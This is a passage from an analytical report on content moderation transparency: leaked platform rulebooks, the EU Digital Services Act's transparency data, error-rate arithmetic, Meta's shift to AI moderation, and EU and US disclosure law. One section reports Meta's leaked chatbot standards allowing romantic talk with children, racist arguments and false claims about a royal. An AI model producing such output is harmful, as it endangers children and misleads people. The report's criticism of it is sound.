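The leaked list did not show how moderators applied it. It included the Oromo Liberation Army, an Ethiopian rebel group. Global Voices' *Facebook’s ‘Dangerous Individuals and Organizations’ list concerns Oromo users in Ethiopia* (2021) reports that some Oromo users said they could not even mention the group's name on Facebook. But the list classed the group as a violent non-state actor, and the rules for that tier, Tier 2, allowed users to name it and even praise its nonviolent actions. If Facebook was removing posts just for naming the group, it was breaking its own rules. Users could now cite the rule, but they would have needed a record of removals to show that Facebook was breaking it.

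The Oversight Board had recommended in early 2021 that Facebook publish the list, or at least some examples from it. Meta said it was weighing the safety of its staff and the risk of helping its adversaries. The Board's record of its recommendations shows that Meta eventually declined. According to the digital rights group SMEX, Meta later withheld aggregate figures about the list too, arguing that people could misinterpret them without seeing the list.

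The leak drew plenty of criticism, but Facebook did not publish an official version of the list. The public was left with a snapshot from 2021. Facebook updates the list regularly, so a user who relied on the snapshot today could easily be wrong about who is on the list.

### Other platforms

A company can also respond to a leak by saying the rules are out of date. In March 2020 The Intercept (2020) published TikTok documents that told moderators to limit the audience of videos showing poverty, including videos filmed in homes with cracked walls. TikTok told Tubefilter's *TikTok Moderation Guidelines Show Users Were Punished For Political Content* (2020) it had retired the guidelines in early 2019 and had never used them for American users. It pointed to new Community Guidelines it had published two months before the leak. If TikTok's account is true, neither the leak nor the Guardian's earlier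 reporting on its moderation caused it to drop the old rules, because both came after the change.

Detailed public rules like Facebook's did not become the norm. *Community Guidelines Make this the Best Party on the Internet* (Schaffner, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic comparison of platforms' published policies. It covered the rules on copyright, harmful speech and misleading content at the 43 largest platforms that host users' content, using over 1,000 pages of policy text. The text was often scattered across each site, and platforms rarely defined what they intended to moderate.

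Users also rarely had recourse after a platform acted against them, except in copyright cases. Copyright is the only one of the three topics with detailed legislation, and Schaffner and colleagues attribute some of the variation between policies to differences in the law. This makes it doubtful that publishing rules alone leads to appeals. Facebook introduced the two together, but many platforms publish rules and offer only limited appeals.

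### Google's guidelines for search raters

Google pays more than 10,000 people to rate its search results, and it has gone further than Facebook in publishing their instructions. But the first public version, in 2013, had only 43 pages, while the most recent private version had 161. Search Engine Land's *Google Gutted Its Search Quality Rating Guidelines For Public Release* found that Google had cut many of the worked examples and a detailed section on judging the quality of a page. Google acknowledged that the public document was abridged, calling it a "Cliff's Notes" version.

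In November 2015 Google released the full guidelines. Google (2015) explained that it had just finished a major revision because so many people now searched on their phones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Publishes The Full Version Of The Search Quality Rating Guidelines* (2015) notes that the guidelines had leaked in 2011, and that Jennifer Slegg, an outside specialist, had a leaked copy from October 2015. Google did not give the leaks as a reason, so their influence is uncertain. Slegg could, however, compare her copy with the official release and confirm that it was complete. Outsiders without such a copy have to trust that a company's public rules match its internal ones.

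Google has kept the document up to date, and a log at the end lists the changes. It had grown to 182 pages by September 2025, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025). This shows that a large company can publish a full rulebook with examples for more than a decade.

But the raters do not decide what happens to any particular website. Google says that a rater typically compares search results from the current system with results from a version that engineers are testing, and that the ratings help it decide whether the new version is better. The guidelines are therefore less sensitive than a moderator's instructions. They also reveal less about outcomes, since a website's owner can learn what Google wants its system to favour but not how the system will rank her page.

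The ratings may have more influence than this description suggests. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports court testimony that Google uses raters' scores, together with search logs, in a ranking model called RankEmbed. If so, the guidelines resemble the instructions that AI developers give to the people whose judgments train a reward model. Such instructions show what the developers intended, but the trained model may have learned something else.

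### Meta's rules for chatbots

In August 2025 Reuters reported on a leaked Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters text, says the standards allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed a chatbot to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and to falsely claim that a living member of the British royal family had a disease, as long as it added that the claim was untrue.

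According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Internal review does not always catch what outsiders would immediately find unacceptable, and this case is perhaps the best evidence in the history that publication can improve a rulebook.

Meta removed the passages about romantic conversations with children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies". Senator Markey complained that Meta had not revised the rules until the report made them public, but by Reuters' account Meta removed the passages before publication, in response to its questions. The sequence leaves little doubt that the reporting caused the deletion. But the spokesman said Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters had flagged, and the company declined to share the updated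 document.

Later that year The Decoder (2025) reported that Meta had updated its chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romantic topics. This change is harder to attribute to the leak alone, because politicians were also pressing the company. In *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, Hawley (2025) demanded every draft and version of the standards on behalf of a US Senate inquiry. He also demanded the specifications of Meta's classifiers, its "evaluator guidelines" and any "known gaps/exceptions".

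The software developer Willison (2025) thought it understandable that Meta had kept the standards confidential, but he was frustrated because he considers such documents some of the best available descriptions of how AI systems are supposed to behave. Meta's spokesman said the company had prohibited romantic role play with minors but had enforced the ban inconsistently. If so, the leaked passages contradicted another Meta policy, and a parent who had read both would still not have known what a chatbot would say to her child.

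## What do transparency reports reveal about automated moderation?

Transparency reports give figures on how many posts a platform removed, how many of those decisions were automated, and how many it later reversed. These figures could in principle reveal a gap between the platform's rules for moderators and the decisions made, but most of those published so far are too coarse or unreliable for that.

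### From government requests to a company's own decisions

Google began publishing counts of government requests in 2010, and other companies followed. These reports showed what governments demanded, but they left out the far larger number of posts that companies removed under their own rules. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), 99% of platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025 enforced their own terms. Facebook first published figures on its own enforcement in 2018. Even so, *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that many platforms' reports prioritize government requests.

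Companies liked to report the share of removed content that their software had found by itself. In 2018 Zuckerberg told the US Senate that AI had flagged 99% of the ISIS and Al Qaeda content Facebook removed "before any human sees it", according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. That figure covers only posts Facebook removed and classed as terrorist, so it doesn't show how many of them were harmless or how much terrorist content stayed up.

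### The Santa Clara Principles

In 2018 a group of human rights organisations, advocates and academics drew up the Santa Clara Principles. Under the original version, companies should publish the numbers of posts removed and accounts suspended, tell affected users the reason, and let them appeal. Twelve major companies have since endorsed the principles, including Meta, Google and Apple.

In a 2020 consultation on revising the Santa Clara Principles, APC (2020), an association of digital rights groups, complained that transparency reports were mainly numbers and asked for more information about how companies make decisions. The pandemic made this more urgent because many platforms said they would rely more on automation, and some suspended appeals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation*.

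The 2021 revision has a separate list of disclosures for automation. Companies should disclose when they use automated processes, for which kinds of content, and with how much human oversight. They should publish accuracy rates, including changes over time and differences between languages and content categories, and report how many appeals succeed when software first flagged the post. They should also publish "the key criteria used by automated processes for making decisions".

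That last item comes closest to asking for an effective policy, but it is ambiguous. A company could publish its prompt and claim to have disclosed the criteria. If a guard model gives the same verdict with or without the rule in its prompt, publishing the prompt would not disclose the criteria the model applies. The principles are also voluntary, and their drafters did not intend them as a template for regulation.

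### How much is automated?

The EU's Digital Services Act made transparency reports compulsory, and platforms must now use a common template. The first standardised reports were due in late February 2026 and cover July to December 2025. The Act also created a public database in which platforms file a "statement of reasons" for each moderation decision. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compared the reports of the eight largest social media platforms with the 630 million statements they filed for the same six months.

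TikTok labelled 91% of its statements as fully automated. X labelled almost all of its decisions as manual, although it made nearly all of them on the day the user posted the content. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in their reports but classified no statements as fully automated. Pinterest reported very high levels of full automation, but 99% of its statements described decisions as only partly automated.

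In *Trading nuance for scale*, Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) analysed 439 million earlier statements and found that platforms enforced the vast majority of decisions automatically. That is probably right in general, but the figures for individual platforms depend heavily on what each one calls automated, so readers can't use them to rank platforms.

### Error rates that don't measure the same thing

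The standard template asks for three measures of how well the automated systems perform. Precision is the share of automatic removals that were correct. Recall is the share of violating posts that the system caught. Accuracy is the share of all its verdicts that were correct. If all three describe the same items, they also imply what share of those items broke the rules:

1 − accuracy = v × [(1 − R) + R(1 − P)/P]

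Here v is the share of violating items, P is precision and R is recall. The first term in the brackets covers missed violations and the second covers wrongful removals. The table shows the figures that Trujillo and colleagues collected and the value of v calculated from them. That value is approximate because some platforms rounded their figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violating items |
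|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | Under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | Under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | About 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | About 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | No value fits |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | About 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | About 75% |
| YouTube, user content | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | About 1% |

Recall, the share of violations caught, is 94% for TikTok and 52% for Facebook, but the two figures may not be comparable because the companies seem to have tested different kinds of posts. TikTok's figures are consistent with each other only if almost everything in its test set broke the rules, which suggests that it tested posts that had already been flagged. Its recall would then leave out violations that were never flagged. Facebook's figures imply a test set more like ordinary posts, so its lower recall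 may be more informative.

Snapchat's figures can't all describe the same items, because that precision and recall would make accuracy at least 89%. The figures may be averages across countries, or come from different samples. The *European Union DSA Transparency Report (Version 2.0)* (2026) from Snap, Snapchat's parent company, replaced the original February report on 1 April.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its systems missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violating posts. Their accuracy is still 98.9%, the same as if they had never flagged anything. YouTube probably measured recall in some unusual way, since it reported 99.96% recall for advertisements.

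*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026), a purely theoretical paper by three Meta employees, explains how such differences can arise. It points out that EU rules name precision and recall and require platforms to describe their methods, but don't define accuracy. To report accuracy, a platform can have people re-review a random sample of decisions. It can also count the decisions that nobody overturned on appeal, which is cheaper but lets it improve its score by granting fewer appeals. Or it can offer only a description in words, which leaves nothing to test.

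### What reversals can prove

Over two years, users in the EU appealed 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, or almost 50 million. That rate can't be applied to all moderation decisions, because people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, and many who have one never appeal.

Agarwal and colleagues show that reversals are still useful as a minimum. If R is now the number of removals a platform reversed and ε is the share of those reversals that did not correct a real mistake, the number of wrongful removals F satisfies:

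F ≥ (1 − ε)R

Suppose a platform promises that at most 3% of its removals will be wrong, then removes a million posts and reverses 47,000 of those removals. If every reversal was justified, at least 4.7% of the removals were wrong. The platform has missed its target unless more than 36% of the reversals were unjustified, for example because it restored correctly removed posts as a goodwill gesture. This holds regardless of who chose to appeal, because wrongful removals that nobody appealed can only raise the error rate.

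The test can show that a platform missed its target, but not that it met it. It also needs a target, which EU rules don't require platforms to set in advance. A falling number of reversals could mean that the evaluator improved or that the platform became stricter about appeals.

Users can also take a dispute to an independent settlement body such as Appeals Centre Europe, which handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube (*Transparency Report*, 2026). According to the European Commission, such bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025 and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. These disputes are a tiny and unusual sample, but the result suggests that platforms' own reviews leave many mistakes uncorrected.

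### A database of verdicts without posts

The EU database contains billions of verdicts but not the posts they apply to, which makes it hard to extract policies from it. Kim and colleagues could infer criteria from Reddit removals because they had both the comments and the moderators' decisions. The EU's statements contain only details such as the date, the type of content and the ground for the decision, and researchers can't connect them to particular posts. Leaving out the posts is understandable, since publishing content that users had removed would raise privacy problems.

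The stated reasons could partly make up for it, but they are usually vague. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) reports that most statements cite only a violation of the platform's terms. Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026), in *When Transparency Falls Short*, examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024. On average, platforms put 41% of their recent statements in a catch-all category for content outside the "scope of platform service", compared with 43% when the database began. TikTok, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn never filled in any of the optional fields. TikTok also reported in about 12,000 statements that it had moderated content before the user published it. These were only 0.1% of its statements for the day, but a basic check would have caught them.

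More specific labels can help researchers explain a spike in statements. The number of LinkedIn's statements rose sharply in September 2024. LinkedIn had labelled many of them as concerning harm to civic discourse or elections, so Tessa and colleagues could tell that it was removing comments with election misinformation, some about 45 days old. They couldn't explain most of the other spikes they examined.

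Many totals don't match either. For the second half of 2025, YouTube reported about 30 million actions it took against user content on its own initiative under its terms, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 in the database. X reported 21 million such actions and filed no statements for them. Facebook's two totals were much closer, at 172 million and 184 million.

### Two evaluators with identical totals

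Better data would fix many of these problems, but even an accurate total can hide an important part of an evaluator's policy. Suppose a platform has 100,000 posts, of which 5,000 break the rules. Evaluators A and B each miss 500 violations and wrongly remove 500 acceptable posts. A's wrongful removals are spread evenly across all users, while B's all fall on one group, perhaps speakers of a dialect, who wrote 5,000 of the 95,000 acceptable posts.

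| | Evaluator A | Evaluator B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 90% | 90% |
| Recall | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Group's acceptable posts removed | About 26 of 5,000 (0.53%) | 500 of 5,000 (10%) |
| Other acceptable posts removed | About 474 of 90,000 (0.53%) | 0 of 90,000 |

A and B have identical headline figures, but a member of the group is 19 times as likely to have an acceptable post removed under B as under A.

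Appeals can make B look like the better evaluator. Suppose members of the group appeal 10% of wrongful removals, perhaps because the form isn't in their language, while everyone else appeals 40%, and every appeal succeeds. The platform would then reverse about 192 of A's removals and 50 of B's. If it defines accuracy as the share of removals it didn't reverse, A scores 96.2% and B scores 99%. Agarwal and colleagues warn that counts of reversals can't be used to detect discrimination.

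Separate figures for the group would expose B immediately. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* recommends continually testing how automated systems perform for the users most at risk. The EU template requires error rates for each of the 24 official languages, which helps if the group's language is one of them. But only Facebook and Instagram covered all 24 in the first standardised reports, while Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave figures by country instead. Arabic is not an official EU language, so even a complete report could contain nothing about how an evaluator treats the word "shaheed".

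### The leaked figure on Arabic posts

The best-known figure on wrongful removals comes from internal Facebook documents leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen. Citing those documents, York and McSherry (2026) write in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that algorithms for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close*, a WIRED article, traces the figure to a December 2020 review of moderation in the Middle East and North Africa. Facebook told WIRED that the figure was wrong and that it had seen no evidence of such poor performance.

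The 77% figure is also easy to misread. It probably means that 77% of the posts the algorithms flagged were harmless, not that the algorithms flagged 77% of all harmless Arabic posts, which would have removed most of the Arabic content on Facebook. That is still a high error rate, but it affects a much smaller share of speech. For example, if 77% of 5,000 removals are wrong and there are 95,000 acceptable posts, about 4% of the acceptable posts are removed.

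EFF argues that automated moderation has become permanent while the safeguards have not kept up, and this argument does not depend on the one old number. It accepts that automation spares people from reviewing horrific material, but wants it to assist human moderators, not replace them. It asks companies to disclose when and how they use automation, audit it regularly for bias, especially in neglected languages and conflict zones, and have people decide appeals. It also opposes laws that would effectively require automated moderation. The bias audits would address the problem of evaluator B better than more totals would, although EFF does not explicitly ask companies to publish the results.

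### Meta's 13 percent

In 2025 Meta said that language models were beginning to outperform people in "select policy areas", according to WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*. By November 2026 Meta had said, in a statement quoted by Harrison Dupré, that its latest tests showed the new systems make on average 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations.

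Meta staff, by contrast, complain that the tools remove legitimate posts and, as heise online reports, hide others. They also told the Guardian that "skeleton teams" now handle moderation, some with only a third or half of their former staff (quoted in Heer, 2026, *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*). One employee said it had become much harder to reach someone who could fix a mistake, even for people who know somebody at Meta. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users who lose an account by mistake can often appeal only to more AI.

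Both accounts could be true. Staff hear about failures more than successes, so their reports can't establish an error rate. Meta's figures are averages, which could improve while results in some languages got worse. The 13% reduction is also hard to interpret without knowing the human reviewers' error rate. If reviewers are wrong in 10% of removals, the new systems are wrong in 8.7%, and if reviewers are wrong in 2%, the systems are wrong in 1.7%. Wrongful removals can also rise in number while the error rate falls. If the new systems make twice as many removals as people did, with a 13% lower error rate, they produce 74% more wrongful removals.

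Meta's statement left out the details outsiders would need to check its claim: what it counted as a mistake, who decided the correct answers, and how many mistakes people and AI each made on the same random sample, with separate figures for each language and type of violation. Agarwal and colleagues warn that if an evaluator, the appeal reviewers and the auditors all misread a policy in the same way, measured precision goes up and reversals go down. This is a risk at Meta, which reportedly trained its models partly on reviewers' decisions in appeals. Having independent experts judge part of the sample without seeing Meta's labels would help detect shared misreadings.

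Checking the staff accounts would take different evidence. Native speakers could judge random samples of removals from before and after the change, in the languages where employees say the tools do worst. Meta could also publish how many appeals reach a person, how long they take and how many succeed. The appeals data matter because an evaluator that makes fewer mistakes may still leave users worse off if nobody is available to correct them.

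## What must platforms disclose by law about automated moderation?

The main laws on content moderation in the European Union and the United States do not expressly require a platform to determine and publish its AI evaluator's effective policy. EU law comes closer, because regulators can demand explanations that the public never sees, and individuals can demand them for some decisions about themselves. In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a state can make a platform say, and the duties that have survived in court mostly let the platform decide how much to disclose.

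### Terms of service under the Digital Services Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online services since February 2024. Article 14 requires providers to explain in their terms any restrictions on what users post. The explanation must cover the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" they use for moderation, including algorithmic decision-making and human review.

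Article 14 covers the written policy, or at least the published part of it. It is doubtful that it covers more, because it requires platforms to give users information about their tools, not the tools themselves. A platform that says automated systems detect and remove violating posts has disclosed that an evaluator exists, and Article 14 does not specify how much more it must disclose. A regulator who wanted the terms to include the prompt or the thresholds would have to rely on very general wording.

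The Act is more specific about recommender systems, which choose and rank the posts people see. Under Article 27, a platform's terms must give the main parameters of these systems, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. The Act doesn't require the same for moderation, though ranking and moderation are hard to separate, since a platform may demote a post at one classifier score and remove it at a slightly higher one.

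Article 14 also requires platforms to enforce their restrictions in a diligent, objective and proportionate way, with due regard to users' fundamental rights. A platform could breach this duty, even if its terms are clear, by using an evaluator whose wrongful removals fall mainly on speakers of one dialect. The duty therefore applies to the effective policy but does not require platforms to publish it.

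Platforms must also tell users about significant changes to their terms. This duty would not cover a model switch, such as Meta's reported move from Gemini to Muse Spark, because the terms can stay the same.

### Error rates and reasons

Article 15 requires a moderation report at least once a year. The report must describe the platform's automated tools and their precise purposes, give indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and list any safeguards. The largest services report every six months and break the accuracy figures down by official EU language. Small companies are exempt unless their service is one of the largest. An error rate gives only aggregate information about the effective policy, and the first standardised reports showed that such aggregates can mean little when each platform measures them differently.

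Article 17 requires a hosting service to send the user a "clear and specific statement of reasons" when it removes a post, makes it less visible or suspends an account. The statement must identify the rule and explain why the post broke it, give the facts behind the decision, mention any use of automated means, and tell the user how to challenge the decision.

A good statement would tell the woman who called her dead cousin "shaheed" that a classifier flagged her post, a reviewer removed it, and the platform read the word as praise for a terrorist. But a platform could try to comply by quoting its rule on terrorism and saying that the post violates it. Most statements in the EU's public database cite little more than a breach of the terms.

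Article 17 doesn't require a platform to test whether the reason it gives led to the verdict. Arguably it should, because the statement must include the facts and circumstances the platform relied on, and an explanation that a language model invents afterwards is not one of them. On that reading, a platform that sends generated reasons without checking them would risk breaching Article 17 whenever they are wrong. On a looser reading, the platform only needs to show that the post breaks the rule, even if the evaluator reacted to something else.

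A service doesn't have to send a statement if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the post is deceptive, high-volume commercial content such as spam. The duty also doesn't cover removals ordered by public authorities, which have their own notice rules.

Users can then complain to the platform. Under Article 20, qualified staff must supervise decisions on these complaints, and platforms can't make those decisions solely by automated means. This gives EU users some protection against a problem reported at Meta, in which people lose an account and can appeal only to more AI. The amount of protection depends on what "supervision" involves, and would be very small if one employee approved a thousand recommendations an hour.

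### Audits and risk assessments

Further duties apply only to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 37 requires these services to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors must have access to all relevant data and premises, and they give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative.

The auditors assess whether the service complies with the Act, not whether its evaluator follows its community standards. The two overlap under Article 14, which requires platforms to enforce their rules objectively. An auditor could test this by sending matched posts about different groups through the evaluator and comparing the verdicts. But a platform can pass an audit even if its evaluator applies many unwritten rules, as long as none of them breaches the Act.

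The largest services must also assess the risks their systems create, including risks to freedom of expression and risks from their moderation systems. They must do this every year and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. A system that hands most moderation decisions to language models looks like such a function, so Meta should arguably have assessed its new system before using it in the EU.

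Under Article 42, a service must publish its audit and risk reports, but it can remove confidential information and anything that would create significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security or harm users. It could use these exceptions to withhold a prompt, and perhaps a detailed account of an evaluator's blind spots. It must still send regulators the complete reports and its reasons for each cut.

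### Access for regulators and researchers

The law gives regulators the most access. Under Article 40, a very large platform must, on request, explain "the design, the logic, the functioning and the testing" of its algorithmic systems. Article 69 lets the European Commission inspect a company's premises and require the company to provide access to its algorithms and explain them. Article 72 lets the Commission order similar access to monitor compliance, and appoint outside experts to help.

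According to the Act's preamble, regulators might request data on the accuracy, functioning and testing of moderation systems, and in some cases training data and algorithms. These powers clearly cover the operative instructions. They could also extend to an effective policy the platform doesn't know, because experts with access to an evaluator could run their own test items through it and infer rules from the verdicts.

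Regulators keep most of what they learn this way confidential, because professional secrecy covers the information they collect. If the Commission found that an evaluator flags a dialect too often, it could make the platform fix the problem. Users might learn about the problem from a published decision, but they would have no right to the underlying test results.

Article 40 gives researchers a narrower right to obtain data from very large platforms to study systemic risks in the EU or the measures platforms take against those risks. A national regulator must first vet the researchers, checking among other things that they belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests and can protect the data. A platform can ask the regulator to change a request if access would endanger trade secrets or the security of its service, but it must propose another way of providing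 the data.

The Commission's detailed rules for this procedure took effect in October 2025. They list information about moderation systems and archives of moderated content as examples of data that researchers might request. Such an archive could supply the posts that the EU's public database lacks, so this procedure may be the most promising legal route to extraction by outsiders. It is open only to researchers studying systemic risks, so a user can't use it to find out why her own account lost its reach.

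### Enforcement so far

The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. In December 2025 it issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, for deceptive use of the blue check mark, an inadequate ad archive, and obstacles to researchers seeking public data. None of these grounds concerned the rules an evaluator applies. X has challenged the fine in the EU's General Court.

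Two months earlier, the Commission had announced preliminary findings that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome for researchers to get public data. It also said that Facebook's and Instagram's appeal systems did not appear to let users explain their side or provide evidence. These cases concern ways of checking or challenging an evaluator's verdicts. They are easier to prove than a claim that an explanation of an algorithm was not detailed enough, because anyone can see that a form is missing, whereas the Commission would have to study the algorithm before it could judge the explanation.

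### The first chatbot under the strictest rules

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine and Reddit and Roblox as very large platforms. This was the first such designation for an AI chatbot, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (Slaughter and May) reports that this brought the total to 28 services and that the three new ones have until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties.

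OpenAI will then have to undergo yearly audits and assess ChatGPT's risks, and regulators will be able to demand explanations of the service's algorithmic systems. Those systems seem to include the guard models that block requests, though the Act was written with search results and user posts in mind. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the service.

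The man who asked which cleaning products give off poisonous gas would probably have no right under the Act to learn why he got a refusal. The duty to give reasons in Article 17 applies to hosting services, and being designated as a search engine doesn't make a chatbot one. Article 17 also covers restrictions on content that users supply, and it is a stretch to describe a refusal to answer that way. The Commission could, however, ask OpenAI how the system that refused him works.

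### The right to an explanation

Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people the right to access their personal data and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. These are mainly fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on the person.

For years it was unclear how much a company had to explain. The EU Court of Justice gave the leading answer in February 2025 in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found she was not creditworthy. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it reached the result.

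The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to obtain the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not satisfy the duty, because an ordinary person couldn't understand either. The Court suggested that a company might tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result.

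This comes closer to requiring disclosure of the effective policy than the Digital Services Act's public duties do. The words "actually applied" make it hard for a company to answer with its written policy alone if the evaluator did something else. The Court's suggestion also resembles the test of replacing "shaheed" with "late" and running the evaluator again. A company that doesn't know why its evaluator reached a verdict would have to investigate before it could answer truthfully.

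Dun & Bradstreet had relied on trade secrecy, and Austrian law generally excluded access that would reveal a trade secret. The Court rejected such a blanket exclusion. If a company believes an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much of it, if any, the person may see.

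The right has several limits in moderation. Removing one post may not affect someone significantly enough for the right to apply, although losing an account used for work probably would. A person learns only about the use of her own data, so she can't demand figures on how the evaluator treats other speakers of her dialect. And if a human reviewer makes a real decision, it is no longer solely automated.

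However, a company can't avoid the rules on automated decisions just by putting an employee at the end of the process. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank draws strongly on the score. By analogy, a classifier score might count as the decision if reviewers nearly always follow it. The platform has the data to check whether they do.

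In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the GDPR that would let companies refuse access requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Most people who ask a platform about a suspension want to get their account back, so a broad reading of "abuse" would make the right of access much less useful to them.

### Drivers and a restricted X account

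In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the right to two ride-hailing platforms, Uber and Ola, in cases brought by their drivers. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts after its systems flagged suspected fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that their role was much more than symbolic. It treated some of the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain them. It also ordered Ola to explain automated systems that included a fraud probability score.

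In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply properly with the judgment and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. Someone who wins a right to an explanation may therefore have to go back to court over whether the explanation is good enough.

Danny Mekić, a Dutch technology researcher, brought the case closest to moderation. In October 2023 he posted on X about criticism of an EU proposal to scan private messages for child abuse material. X's systems associated the post with child sexual exploitation and made his account harder to find, and X did not tell him at first. This is a familiar error, in which an evaluator classifies discussion of abuse as abuse.

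Mekić won two cases against X in the Amsterdam District Court in July 2024. In one, the court found that X had breached Article 17 of the Digital Services Act by failing to give him adequate reasons for restricting his account. In the other, it held under the GDPR that the restriction was an automated decision that significantly affected Mekić, who used the account professionally. It ordered X to give him meaningful information about the logic involved, and did not accept a general appeal to trade secrets and system security as grounds for refusing.

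So the GDPR can apply even to a restriction that leaves every post online. But Mekić had to go to court over a mistake that X had by then reversed, and few users would do that. He also won an explanation only for himself, so if the same evaluator was restricting other people who wrote about the proposal, they would have had to find out and sue separately.

### Compelled speech in the United States

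In the United States, a law that requires a company to disclose information compels it to speak, and the First Amendment protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. Courts normally apply strict scrutiny to laws that compel speech based on its content. The state must show that such a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds.

Commercial disclosures are an important exception. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), an Ohio lawyer had advertised that losing clients would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require that disclosure. Under the resulting test, a state can require disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unjustified or unduly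 burdensome.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, has used this test to uphold calorie counts on restaurant menus and mercury labels on light bulbs. It refused to apply the test when New York City required anti-abortion pregnancy centres to say whether they provided abortions. Most of the litigation over moderation depends on whether a platform's rules are more like a calorie count or a statement about abortion.

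Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 that restricted how platforms could moderate and required them to explain their moderation decisions. Florida's law required platforms to give users a thorough rationale for each removal. One federal appeals court blocked this requirement as too burdensome for platforms that remove millions of posts, while another upheld a similar requirement in Texas. Both requirements resemble Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, and the court challenges show how much harder it is to require explanations for individual decisions in the United States.

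In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had properly considered the full range of services the laws covered. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations unduly burden expression. The majority also wrote that a platform engages in expression when it compiles and curates other people's speech, which strengthened the companies' position. The Florida case is still unresolved, since the trial judge refused in June 2026 to decide it for either side without a trial (Masnick, 2026, *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey*, Techdirt).

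*Moody* did not settle whether the First Amendment protects curation done by a machine. In a concurring opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett considered a platform that tells an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and lets a language model decide what is hateful. She questioned whether a human being with First Amendment rights had then made an expressive choice. If courts come to share this doubt, states may have more freedom to require disclosure of what a model does than of what its operator intended. A platform would answer that humans still choose the model, instruct it and decide to keep it.

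### California's reporting law

California's AB 587, passed in 2022, required large social media companies to post their terms and send the state a report twice a year. X sued. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Smith separated the report into parts in his opinion for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

The disputed parts concerned six categories, including hate speech, extremism and disinformation. A company had to state whether its terms defined each category, give the definitions and policies, and report how many posts it had flagged and acted on. It had to break those counts down by whether AI software had flagged the post or taken the action, and report how many appeals had succeeded. A company that left out or misrepresented required information risked penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

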